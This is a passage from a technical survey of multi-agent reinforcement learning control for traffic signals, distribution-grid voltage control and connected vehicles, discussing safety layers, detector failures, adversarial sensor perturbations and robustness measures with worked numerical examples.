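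The controller decides which lights are green. In the United States, it typically divides traffic into eight phases, each serving one movement, such as a left turn from the main street. Phases 1 to 4 form one ring and phases 5 to 8 another, and one phase from each ring is green at a time. A barrier separates the main-street phases (1, 2, 5 and 6) from the cross-street phases (3, 4, 7 and 8), and both rings must cross it together. The eight permitted pairs are therefore phase 1 or 2 with phase 5 or 6, and phase 3 or 4 with phase 7 or 8. Each green must last for a minimum time. Between conflicting greens, the controller inserts clearance times, a yellow light followed by a short red in all directions, so that the last cars can leave the junction.

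A separate device, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage at the lamps. If two conflicting movements have green at once, it overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. The monitor works even when the controller's software is wrong, so it provides protection against conflicting greens that a reward penalty cannot guarantee.

| Function | What the policy may do |
|---|---|
| Next pair of phases | Request any permitted pair |
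| Length of green | Extend it between the minimum and the maximum |
| Minimum green, yellow and red clearance | Nothing |
| Barrier and list of compatible movements | Nothing |
| Conflict monitor and flashing mode | Nothing |

With this division, a bad policy can still create long queues or keep drivers on a side street waiting, but it can't produce conflicting greens unless both the controller and the monitor fail.

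### Choosing among eight phase pairs

Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the controller's rules into the policy with invalid action masking. The policy network scores each of the eight pairs, and the program replaces the score of every forbidden pair with a large negative number before a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three pairs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the others are negligible. Without the mask, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the barrier rules out the first pair, the other two get about 73% and 27%. During minimum green and clearance, the mask allows only the current choice.

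The rules also determine when the policy needs to act. If one ring has 4 seconds of clearance left and its next phase has a minimum green of 8 seconds, the policy has no decision to make about that ring for 12 seconds. If the other ring has 3 seconds of minimum green left, the next decision comes after 3 seconds. Once a green has passed its minimum, the policy decides every second whether to extend it.

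Al Rafi and colleagues tested policies trained in a simulator where any phase could follow any other. The test environment used signal plans from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, which restrict the order of phases. Three of the five settings ruled out about 43% of the changes between phases, and the strictest allowed only one next phase after each green. When the policy requested a forbidden change, the controller ignored the request and kept the current green. Adding a shield, which replaces a forbidden request with the policy's highest-ranked permitted one, improved every method they combined it with.

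Delays did much more harm than forbidden changes. Some signals show drivers a countdown before they change, so a command takes effect only after the countdown ends. Al Rafi and colleagues tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds with a decision every 10 seconds, so two to six commands were always waiting to take effect. Training under the delay recovered little of the lost performance if the policy still acted on the current queues. Predicting what the traffic would be when the command took effect recovered most of it, even when the real delay was longer than the 20 seconds the methods assumed. Developers should therefore measure the time between a command and the light change before training.

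### Learned policies against tuned timing

Many studies compare learned policies only with a fixed timetable. Actuated control is a more realistic baseline and harder to beat, because it extends a green light while cars keep arriving and ends it when they stop arriving.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compares a learned policy with actuated control at one hypothetical junction with all eight phases. Software used by engineers optimized the actuated timing separately for each demand pattern. On the pattern used in training, the policy reduced average delay by 11.1% to 30.0%, depending on the movement. A policy trained on three patterns did about as well, with reductions of 11.1% to 31.7%.

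On the least familiar pattern, the first policy had longer eastbound delays than actuated control, while the second still did better than actuated control on most movements. The test favored actuated control because the software had tuned the actuated timing to the new pattern. On a real street, the timing plan would not be tuned to unexpected traffic.

Other features of the test favour the policies. The policies receive the number of cars in every approach lane, which ordinary loop detectors can't provide, so better data may explain part of the gain. The test also covers only traffic between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. In lighter traffic the minimum greens largely determine the timing, and in heavier traffic most greens run to their maximum, so a policy has little room to improve the timing in either case.

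Kwesiga and colleagues tested learned signal control on a simulated copy of a real coordinated corridor with seven junctions. Each signal acts on its own counts and green times, while a central critic uses data from all seven during training. They compared the learned policy with the corridor's existing actuated and coordinated plan, which they ran in controller software connected to the simulator. The learned policy reduced travel time by 2% in the main direction of coordination and by 24% in the other, and it also reduced crossing times on the side streets. The small gain in the main direction is plausible, since the existing plan already favours it.

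The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because delay is only part of travel time. If a trip takes 100 seconds, including 40 seconds of delay, a 20% cut in delay shortens the trip by only 8%. Both results also assume that all the detectors work.

### When fixed timing should take over

Detectors fail often. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops, 25% of which reported no data. In their tests, each lane detector fails with a set probability and then reads zero for the whole hour.

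The table shows average travel times in seconds for one junction in Tempe. DQN is a standard Q-learning method, and PressLight is a related method whose reward is based on MaxPressure, the rule that compares queues before and after the junction. The randomized versions were trained with simulated detector faults.

| Detectors failed | PressLight | PressLight, randomized | DQN | DQN, randomized | Fixed timing |
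|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 173 | 154 | 204 | 198 |
| 20% | 169 | 169 | 154 | 186 | 198 |
| 50% | 236 | 208 | 155 | 485 | 198 |
| 70% | 425 | 231 | 370 | 815 | 198 |

Without randomization, PressLight beats fixed timing at 5% and 20% and loses at 50% and 70%. A straight line between the tested points puts the crossover at about 33%:

$$20 + 30 \times \frac{198 - 169}{236 - 169} \approx 33.$$

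DQN still performs much better at 50%, and the same calculation puts the crossover at about 54%. But DQN's travel time more than doubles between 50% and 70%, and no test shows where in that range the increase begins.

A cautious operator would switch to fixed timing once more than 20% of detectors have failed, the highest tested level at which both policies still beat fixed timing. With PressLight, switching slightly too early adds about 29 seconds per trip, while continuing to use it at 70% failure adds 227 seconds. The fixed timing in this test gives each phase 30 seconds. If a tuned timetable cut trip time from 198 to 185 seconds, fixed timing would start to beat PressLight at about 27% failure.

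The percentage of failed detectors is also a crude trigger for switching. On the four other one-junction networks, each policy had the same travel time at failure rates of 5% and 20%, so the same detectors probably failed in both tests. Each result also comes from a single random seed. It would be safer to switch whenever every detector on an approach has failed too, whatever the overall percentage.

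The threshold doesn't hold at other junctions either. In Hangzhou, DQN took 400 seconds at 5% failure, compared with 277 for fixed timing. In Bullhead City, PressLight was slower than fixed timing at every level of failure. On Tempe's 16-signal network, where fixed timing took 133 seconds, both policies were faster than fixed timing at 20% failure and clearly slower at 50%. PressLight became slower at about 23% and DQN at about 26%. PressLight took less time at 70% failure (246 seconds) than at 50% (340 seconds), which again suggests that it matters which detectors fail.

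The backup must not depend on the broken detectors. MaxPressure is simple and often works well, but at the single Tempe junction it took 273 seconds with 5% detector failure, 75 seconds longer than fixed timing. Fixed timing uses no detectors, so their failure can't affect it.

Randomized training, covered above for turning ratios, gave mixed results for detector failures. It raised the failure rate at which PressLight becomes slower than fixed timing from about 33% to 42%, and cut its deficit at 70% failure from 227 seconds to 33. For DQN, it lengthened travel times at every level of failure. On the 16-signal network with 5% failure, it raised PressLight's travel time from 97 seconds to 133, eliminating its advantage over fixed timing. The training faults included noise, shorter detection ranges and failures of 10% to 30% of detectors, so the policies may have learned to rely less on their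 detectors. The randomized figures are averages of the five checkpoints that performed best in the test environment, which an operator couldn't identify before deployment.

### Reconstructing the missing counts

Another program can also repair the policy's input, leaving the policy unchanged. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places such a program between the traffic detectors and the policy. When a separate fault detector flags some readings as unreliable, MDRC estimates the correct values.

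It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to recorded traffic states, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. In use, the missing entries start as noise and become more plausible step by step. At each step $j$, the program combines the real readings with the estimates:

$$\tilde{s}^{\,j-1} = m \odot \tilde{s}^{\,j-1}_{\text{known}} + (1-m) \odot \tilde{s}^{\,j-1}_{\text{unknown}}.$$

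The mask $m$ is 1 for a working detector and 0 for a failed one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The known part contains the real readings with noise added to match the current step. The network also receives recent traffic states and the last signal phase. If the western approach had six cars a few seconds ago and its signal has stayed red since, the network can learn that zero is an unlikely count.

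To prepare the model for new cities, MDRC uses a method called Reptile. Starting from shared parameters $\theta$, the program trains briefly on one city's data, which gives $\phi$. It then moves the shared parameters a small part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu(\phi - \theta).$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, they move a tenth of the way, and the program averages these moves over several cities. The resulting starting point can be adapted to another city with as few as 50 samples.

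The main simulated tests used a 12-junction network in Jinan and a 16-junction network in Hangzhou. Three controllers each ran on five sets of traffic data, for 15 combinations. With a quarter of the detectors missing, MDRC raised the number of combinations that beat fixed timing from 10 to all 15. With half missing, it raised the number from 0 to 9. In one Hangzhou case, MDRC cut travel time from 868 to 395 seconds, compared with 496 for fixed timing. In one Jinan case, it cut travel time from 1,210 to 912 seconds, but fixed timing took only 369. MDRC therefore lets a policy keep controlling the signals through more detector failures, but the junction still needs a backup.

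Unlike retraining, reconstruction leaves normal operation unchanged, because the program only acts when a detector is faulty. Whether it works depends on the reconstruction method. Al Rafi and colleagues tested a simpler method, an autoencoder that gives the policy a cleaned-up version of the readings. At the single Tempe junction with half the detectors failed, DQN took 268 seconds with the autoencoder and 155 without it. MDRC's use of past states may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results, but the studies also used different roads and controllers.

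Transfer to a very different city is another weak point. On a New York network of 192 junctions, an MDRC model that had not been adapted to the city did worse with missing data than RobustLight, an earlier diffusion method that needs separate training for each city. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the controller spread local reconstruction errors through the network because it combines data from neighbouring junctions.

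MDRC also depends on the fault detector. With half the readings missing in Jinan, average travel time was 704 seconds without MDRC. With MDRC, it was 485 seconds when the fault detector found 60% of the missing readings and 386 when it found 80%. Fixed timing averaged 428 seconds on the same traffic data, so the repaired policy beat it only at the higher detection rate. The test assumed that the fault detector never reported a working sensor as broken. False alarms would make MDRC replace good readings with estimates, and the harm from that is unknown.

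### From recommendation to green light

Li, Liu and colleagues also connected their system to equipment at a working city junction. A command takes this route:

1. Four roadside radars detect vehicles, and a small industrial computer at the roadside, the edge device, converts the detections into counts of moving and waiting vehicles in each lane.
2. The edge device sends the counts over a fibre-optic link to a server, along with information about the sensors' condition.
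3. MDRC replaces unreliable counts, and an existing control program, FuzzyLight, uses the result to recommend a phase.
4. The server returns the recommendation to the edge device, which checks the control status, whether the phase number is valid and whether the change respects the timing limits.
5. If the recommendation passes, the edge device forwards it to the commercial signal controller, which enforces its own phase and timing rules.

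An invalid recommendation would therefore have to pass two independent sets of checks to reach the lamps. Neither set tests whether a permitted phase suits the traffic.

The system ran for 9.16 hours and completed 32,389 cycles of about one second. A decision was available in all but 69 cycles (99.79%). If the missed cycles were scattered, drivers would hardly notice, but 69 in a row would leave the junction without new recommendations for more than a minute. The server never recommended a phase outside the signal plan in about 32,000 decisions. Assuming independent decisions, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 10,800 at 95% confidence. At one decision per second, that would be up to eight a day, so the checks on the edge device remain necessary.

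The estimated processing time is 38 milliseconds of the one-second cycle, the sum of two separate measurements: about 10 milliseconds for the path from the sensors to the controller and 28 for MDRC on a similar server. The long run recorded only the time from the sensors to the controller, so it is better evidence for the reliability of the connection than for that of MDRC.

The sensor-failure test was also separate, and used an hour of morning traffic recorded by twelve detector channels at a real junction. Li, Liu and colleagues deleted half the channels from the recording and had MDRC reconstruct them from the rest, without using later data. The reconstruction was closer to the real measurements than the incomplete input. But the test didn't change any lights, so it can't show whether the reconstructed counts lead to shorter queues on the street.

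The work reports no street travel times or safety outcomes. A street trial would need to measure both, because a dangerous change may not show up in travel times alone. Simulators offer limited help with safety. Al Rafi and colleagues used the simulator SUMO in place of the street. SUMO turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, so they counted near misses instead. A near miss occurs when a car would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if both kept their speed. For example, a car 10 m behind another and 8 m/s faster has 1.25 seconds left. On a score that weighted near misses heavily, policies trained only on traffic flow did worse on every network than policies trained on that score. The count covers only rear-end conflicts, so a street trial would also have to record conflicts between crossing and turning vehicles, and between vehicles and pedestrians.

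## Power grids: adding learned control to existing voltage and network operation

Inverters on the same power line affect one another's voltage almost at once, whereas traffic signals affect one another through cars that take time to travel between junctions. The inverters also share the line with automatic controls that already correct voltage errors, so a team of learned controllers has to work with these controls rather than replace them all.

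### The existing layers

Engineers give voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, written p.u. for "per unit". A common target band is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. An inverter can raise or lower the voltage at its connection point, or bus, by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in every cycle and delivers no net energy.

Droop control is the fastest layer. Each inverter adjusts its output in proportion to an error that it measures itself, without communication. The rules below are for a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own ("islanded") when the main grid is unavailable. Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, write them as

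$$\omega_i = \omega_{n,i} - m_i P_i, \qquad V_i = V_{n,i} - n_i Q_i.$$

Inverter $i$ lowers its frequency $\omega_i$ as its active power $P_i$ rises, and its voltage $V_i$ as its reactive power $Q_i$ rises. The droop coefficients $m_i$ and $n_i$ set how much frequency and voltage fall per unit of power, starting from the reference values $\omega_{n,i}$ and $V_{n,i}$. With a reference voltage of 380 V and a coefficient of 0.5 V per kilovar, an inverter that supplies 20 kilovars runs at 370 V.

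Droop control therefore leaves a steady error, here 10 V. Secondary control removes it by raising the reference, here to 390 V. On a distribution network, which carries power to customers, the operator's software also performs Volt/VAR optimization. It calculates set-points for inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries to keep voltages in the band and reduce losses.

Grid protection disconnects equipment that is outside its limits. In a simulation in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), some voltages stay below 0.9 p.u., which would typically cause the affected converters to disconnect. Unlike the conflict monitor at a road junction, which puts the signals into a safe state, grid protection can make a voltage problem worse, because a disconnected inverter no longer supports the voltage.

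| Layer | Task | What a learned team could set |
|---|---|---|
| Droop control | React to local measurements within a fraction of a second | Droop coefficients |
| Secondary control | Remove the error that droop control leaves | Voltage and frequency references |
| Volt/VAR optimization | Coordinate the whole network over minutes or hours | Reactive power of each inverter between the operator's updates |
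| Protection | Disconnect equipment outside its limits | Nothing |

*A two timescale voltage control framework* (2026) uses the third option. A slow program schedules the network for uncertain weather, and a team of solar inverters under learned control corrects fluctuations within each hour. On a simulated 33-bus network in highly unstable weather, the average voltage deviation fell by more than half. A learned layer can also sit above the existing controls and act only in an emergency. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes this approach and penalizes the learned controller for acting when there is no attack.

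### Two controllers that correct the same error

Suppose two inverters stand close together near the end of a line. One unit of reactive power changes the voltage by 1% at the inverter's own bus and by 0.9% at its neighbour's. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, describe a common local rule and its effect on the network:

$$\mathbf{q}_{t+1} = \mathbf{q}_t - K\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_t, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{v}}_{t+1} = (I - XK)\,\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_t, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

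Here $\mathbf{q}_t$ is the reactive power of the two inverters at step $t$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_t$ is the voltage deviation at each bus in percent. $X$ contains the sensitivities, and the diagonal matrix $K$ contains each inverter's gain $k$, the correction it makes per percent of error.

If only one inverter acts, a gain of 1 removes the voltage error at its bus in one step. If both buses are 2% above nominal and both inverters act with a gain of 1, each lowers its own voltage by 2% and its neighbour's by 1.8%, so both buses end up 1.8% below nominal.

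| Gain of each inverter | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10% | +0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | −1.80% | +1.62% | −1.46% | +1.31% |
| 1.2 | −2.56% | +3.28% | −4.19% | +5.37% |

At a gain of 1.2, the error grows and leaves the 5% band at the fourth step. An inverter acting alone would be stable at any gain below 2, but the pair is stable only below about 1.05. An agent trained alone would have no reason to learn this tighter limit. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) identifies the same coupling as a main difficulty for independently trained agents. Low gains, however, are slow to correct a difference between the buses. If one bus is 1% high and the other 1% low, the corrections nearly cancel, and at a gain of 0.5 the difference shrinks by only 5% per step.

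Centralized training is one way to find suitable gains, but Dong and Cui show that each inverter can also find them from its own voltage record. They add up the squared deviations over the whole network, with weights from $X^{-1}$, and penalize large gains. If the total covers a single step, its slope with respect to the gain of inverter $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i} = -2\,\tilde v_{0,i}\,\tilde v_{1,i} + \lambda_i k_i,$$

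where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of the penalty on the gain. With a gain of 1 in the example, the first term is $-2 \times 2 \times (-1.8) = 7.2$. The positive slope tells the inverter to lower its gain. With a gain of 0.5 the term is −0.4, so the inverter may raise it slightly. A change of sign from one step to the next reveals the overshoot, and the inverter needs no information about its neighbour.

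The exact formula requires a linear model of the network and assumes that nothing else changes while the inverter records its voltage, so a passing cloud would distort the result. Even so, learned controllers should have to outperform this simple rule as a team before anyone installs them.

Developers can also build stability into a neural network. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), learned controllers without communication must steadily reduce their output as voltage rises, which ensures that the closed loop is stable. Communication allows a more flexible response. In tests with measurement noise of 0.5% and 1%, controllers with more communication kept more of their noise-free performance.

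### Teams on distribution networks

The voltage tasks of Li and colleagues include a 33-bus network with 6 inverter agents and a 141-bus network with 22. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, modified both to test a team of agents on a network whose lines change. Their program removed a non-critical line and added another every 50 three-minute steps on the smaller network and every 30 on the larger one.

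The proposed method, GKAN-MA, extends MADDPG with a central critic that receives the current map of network connections. MAGRL, an earlier method, also uses the network map. The table shows the percentage of steps in which every bus stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., as the median of five training runs.

| Method | 33 buses, fixed | 33 buses, changing | 141 buses, fixed | 141 buses, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
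| GKAN-MA | 98.7 | 98.8 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| MAGRL | 93.7 | 88.2 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| MADDPG | 85.8 | 86.2 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| MAPPO | 71.1 | 75.6 | 65.2 | 65.0 |

GKAN-MA had the best result in every column. On the changing 33-bus network, at least one voltage was outside the band for the equivalent of 18 minutes a day. On the 141-bus network, it was about 3.8 hours a day, which few operators would accept.

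The changing networks were also a mild test of robustness. Three of the four methods in the table did better on the changing 33-bus network than on the fixed one, so the line changes evidently didn't make the task much harder, and the policies had trained with such changes. All the baselines were learning methods, so the results don't show whether ordinary droop control or the operator's optimization would have kept more voltages in the band.

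In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), a team of learned controllers schedules electric-car charging with limited information about the network. The method raises the penalty for voltage violations while they remain too frequent, and it reduced violations by about 45% compared with other learned teams. That is a useful gain, but here too a comparison with existing voltage controls would be more helpful in deciding whether to install the method.

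False readings are more dangerous when they push the whole team in one direction. In the two-inverter example, the voltage rises by 1.9% at both buses if false readings make both inverters supply one unit too much, but changes by only 0.1% if they push the inverters in opposite directions. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that pushes in one direction on a team that dispatches a distribution network. In simulations, even small errors caused overvoltage and much higher losses. Adding a regularizer during training mitigated the attacks.

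*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Yang, Liu and Wu that trains a team of inverters with a penalty similar to ERNIE's. Neither defence guarantees that voltage stays within its band.

Safety guarantees exist for conventional droop control. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which customer voltages and inverter loads stay within their limits despite simultaneous attacks on sensors and commands. A power network that does not meet these conditions may still be safe. An operator who replaces droop control with a neural network would need a new proof to have the same guarantee.

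### Secondary control in islanded microgrids

An islanded microgrid has no large grid to hold its voltage steady. *PowerNet* (2020) was an early attempt to use a team of trained agents for secondary voltage control in these microgrids. Shereen and colleagues later tested how false measurements affect such a team.

The simulated microgrid has four generators and a nominal voltage of 380 V. Each agent receives its own voltage and frequency from the current and previous steps, and sets its voltage reference every 5 milliseconds. One team of agents trained with PPO and another with A2C, a related algorithm, and neither used a robustness method. The comparison included two model-based controllers, one that uses measurements from neighbours and one that, in this microgrid, uses only local measurements.

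For each controller, Shereen and colleagues trained a separate program, the attacker, to alter the voltage readings by up to 0.1 p.u. (38 V) and the frequency readings by up to 0.6 Hz. They then tested every attacker on every controller. The table gives the largest voltage deviation in an episode, averaged over generators and 50 episodes.

| Controller | Attacker trained against this controller | Worst of the four attackers |
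|---|---|---|
| Model-based, with neighbours | 0.166 p.u. | 0.169 p.u. |
| Model-based, local | 0.133 p.u. | 0.133 p.u. |
| Learned, A2C | 0.068 p.u. | 0.089 p.u. |
| Learned, PPO | 0.048 p.u. | 0.066 p.u. |

Both learned teams deviated much less from nominal than the model-based controllers. Even random false readings did more damage to the controller with neighbours than the trained attackers did to the learned teams. But the worst attack still pushed the PPO team 6.6% from nominal on average, outside a 5% band. The attacker responsible was trained against a different controller, so the search against the PPO team had missed a more harmful attack and may have missed others.

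Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned policies are harder to attack because their actions are partly random. Another possible reason is that the policies calculate the reference directly from the last two readings, so the effect of a false reading can't build up as it does in the model-based controllers. Those controllers keep adjusting the reference until the measured error disappears, so a constant false reading of 10% eventually causes a real error of about 10%. The learned policies may also correct real errors less completely for the same reason. Testing this would require producing real voltage drops as large as the false ones and comparing how well each controller removes them.

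Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, reported a much less favourable result. Their six agents worked well on a simulated 14-bus microgrid under normal conditions but became unstable when an attacker falsified measurements or changed the voltage references. These agents rely on shared measurements and communication, whereas those of Shereen and colleagues use only their own readings. This could explain the difference, although the microgrids and attacks also differ. An attacker may not need access to every generator. In most of the cases Shereen and colleagues tested, attacking two of the four generators did almost as much damage as attacking all of them.

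A microgrid has a simple backup for a learned secondary controller. If the references return to their nominal values, droop control continues alone with only its usual steady-state error. This backup depends on detecting the fault first. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) recommends combining robust training with detectors that compare each agent's actions with what its teammates would expect.

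*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) went beyond ordinary simulation, using a real-time test bed to validate learned controllers against attacks on voltage set-points. Such a test can show whether a controller responds quickly enough, and it doesn't expose customers to the controller's mistakes.

Starting from an existing controller may also make training safer and faster. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) first trained their agents to imitate a classical controller that steadies generators after a fault. The agents then stabilized a simulated 39-bus grid in all 24 trials and reduced the average time to stability by 72.4%. Even if the trials were independent, 24 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to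 12% at 95% confidence. Only three of the eight faults were new to the agents.

### Adversarial training with one controller

Much of the robust training for grids uses a single agent that controls the whole network. Chung and Zhang trained one to set all the inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries on a simulated 123-bus network once an hour. It chooses set-points but does not change the droop coefficients.

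During training, an attacker altered the voltage readings by up to 0.1 p.u. to push the agent towards actions with a low estimated value. The attacker used either FGSM, which takes one large step along the gradient, or PGD, which takes 20 smaller steps. The attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes so that the agent could first learn normal operation. The table shows voltage violations over 50 test days (1,200 decisions).

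| Training | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD | 0 | 0 |

The agent trained without attacks also had 650 violations when the readings were correct. The agents trained with attacks earned slightly higher rewards under those conditions, so their protection did not visibly reduce performance. However, the agent trained without attacks learned more slowly, and longer training might have improved it.

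As in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, changes in reward did not match changes in safety. Against the ordinary agent, FGSM reduced the reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused 81% more violations, so an operator who ranked the attacks by reward would have prepared for the less dangerous one.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos, 2024) trains a single agent against the worst solar output and demand within a forecast range. *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids* (Wang and Pal, 2023) applies adversarial training to droop coefficients. Its attacker looks for the smallest change in the coefficients that makes a microgrid unstable. In the two-inverter example, with both gains at 1, an increase of just over 5% would be enough.

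Line failures are an older type of adversarial disturbance. In the 2020 round of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, an opponent program disconnected lines while a single agent ran a simulated grid. Disconnecting lines changes the grid itself, whereas Chung and Zhang's attacker changes only the readings.

A single agent can coordinate all its actions, so none of these results shows that a team would be equally robust.

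| Disturbance | What a test of a team would have to show |
|---|---|
| False voltage readings (Chung and Zhang) | Inverters that receive only their own readings stay within the band when one, several or all readings are false |
| Forecast errors (Chen and colleagues) | The agents prepare for the same worst case instead of each preparing for its own |
| Changed droop coefficients (Wang and Pal) | Several defenders that respond at once do not overshoot together |
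| Disconnected lines | Agents in different areas respond compatibly to a failure that only some of them can observe |

### Measuring robustness in congestion management

Congestion occurs when a power line has to carry more than it safely can. Operators relieve it by switching connections at substations or by changing how much each power plant generates. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, developed ways to measure the robustness and resilience of an assistant that recommends such actions, partly because the EU's AI Act requires robustness without specifying how to measure it.

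They tested one existing agent on a simulated 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. Each of the 35 episodes covered up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Three programs disturbed the agent's input but not the grid:

- The random program removed or distorted individual measurements, for 30 minutes on average.
- The gradient program changed measurements by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's best action look worse.
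- The learned program chose when and how to attack, including by replacing up to three measurements with zero or a very large number.

The robustness measures include the loss of reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, the reward per action taken and the number of recommendations that change. Another measure indicates how similar a changed recommendation is to the original:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\Big(c + \frac{\hat c}{2}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{c_1} + \frac{1}{c_2}\Big), \qquad S = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{s}{s_1} + \frac{s}{s_2}\Big), \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{C + S}{2}.$$

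The two recommendations contain $c_1$ and $c_2$ switching changes, of which $c$ are identical and $\hat c$ are nearly identical. They affect $s_1$ and $s_2$ substations, with $s$ in common. Suppose the original recommendation makes two changes at substation 4, and the new one makes one of those changes plus another at substation 5. Then $C$ is 0.5, $S$ is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.625.

Under random disturbances, the similarity was about 0.005, so the new recommendations had almost nothing in common with the old ones. Even so, the agent usually kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time. At the highest rate of random disturbance, which changed 34 recommendations per 1,000 steps, both fell below 90%. The learned program changed 53 recommendations per 1,000 steps and reduced reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of normal. The timing of bad recommendations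 therefore seems to matter more than their number.

Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience by the area between the normal and disturbed reward curves, the time until performance reaches its lowest point, and the time it then takes to recover. In one example with the gradient program, performance declined for about 190 steps (16 hours) and then recovered over about 110 (9 hours), while the disturbance continued throughout. Li and colleagues measure recovery only after the disturbance ends, so the two sets of resilience scores aren't comparable.

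A program can also score well on these measures because the grid fails early. The learned program caused only 0.38 drops in performance per 1,000 steps, fewer than any other, and its average decline was the shortest. But it also caused the grid to fail much earlier, and there is no recovery to measure after a grid has failed. Resilience scores should therefore be reported with survival times.

An evaluator applying these measures to a team would also have to compare the agents' joint recommendation, because neighbouring agents may each recommend something close to their original action and together overload a line.

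### Advice to operators and use on real grids

In the intended use, a human operator can accept the assistant's recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. Tjhay and colleagues carried out the agent's actions automatically in their test, so the results correspond to an operator who accepts every recommendation. A careful operator might reject a harmful one, but it is harder to recognize if the control-room screen shows the same false measurements that the agent received.

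The EU-funded project AI4REALNET studies this cooperation between people and learned assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's public CORDIS report for the year to September 2025, describes three levels of automation: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full AI control. The project defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks. It also developed agents that negotiate with one another under human supervision.

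In tests with people, the simulators show an operator a situation and the assistant's recommendation, and evaluators assess the operator's workload, trust and experience. The public report describes these procedures but gives no figures on whether operators made better decisions with the assistant. Those figures would matter more than the agent's score alone, because an operator may trust a poor recommendation or ignore a good one.

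The partners include the grid operators RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, according to LF Energy's *AI4REALNET LFE TAC* (2026). Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the assistant's main components are going into an open-source project called AINETUS. Releasing them makes it easier for other operators to examine and test them, but doesn't mean they are in use on a grid.

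TenneT uses an AI-based tool, GridOptions, in a real control room. It gives operators context and recommendations for managing congestion, and the operators decide what to do. This shows that AI-based advice can fit into daily grid operation, but not how well a team of learned controllers would perform if it controlled voltage directly. The inverter and microgrid teams described above ran only in simulation or on a test bed.

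## Connected vehicles: combining a robust policy with a safety filter

Traffic signals and power grids already have devices that limit what a learned policy can do, such as the conflict monitor at a junction. Cars under learned control have no standard equivalent for merging and crossing traffic, so developers have to add their own safety filter. The cars in this section are connected, meaning they exchange information such as positions and speeds by radio.

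### A cautious policy above a predictive controller

*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) presented an early combination of robust training with a safety filter. In its system, Safe-RMM, each car has an upper-level policy that chooses a manoeuvre: change to the left or right lane, drive at full throttle, or stay in lane at one of several lower throttle settings. A lower-level model predictive controller plans steering and acceleration a few steps ahead, subject to barrier constraints.

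MAPPO trains the policy without any sensor errors. The robustness is supposed to come from a worst-case critic, an extra network that Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, developed for single agents. An ordinary critic estimates future reward on the assumption that readings are correct. The worst-case critic, $\underline{Q}$, estimates it on the assumption that every future reading may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction. Its training target is

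$$\underline{y}_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})$ contains the actions the policy might choose if its reading of $s_{t+1}$ were wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. If such an error could turn "wait" into "go" but never into "change lane", the minimum covers waiting and going, and a disastrous lane change doesn't count.

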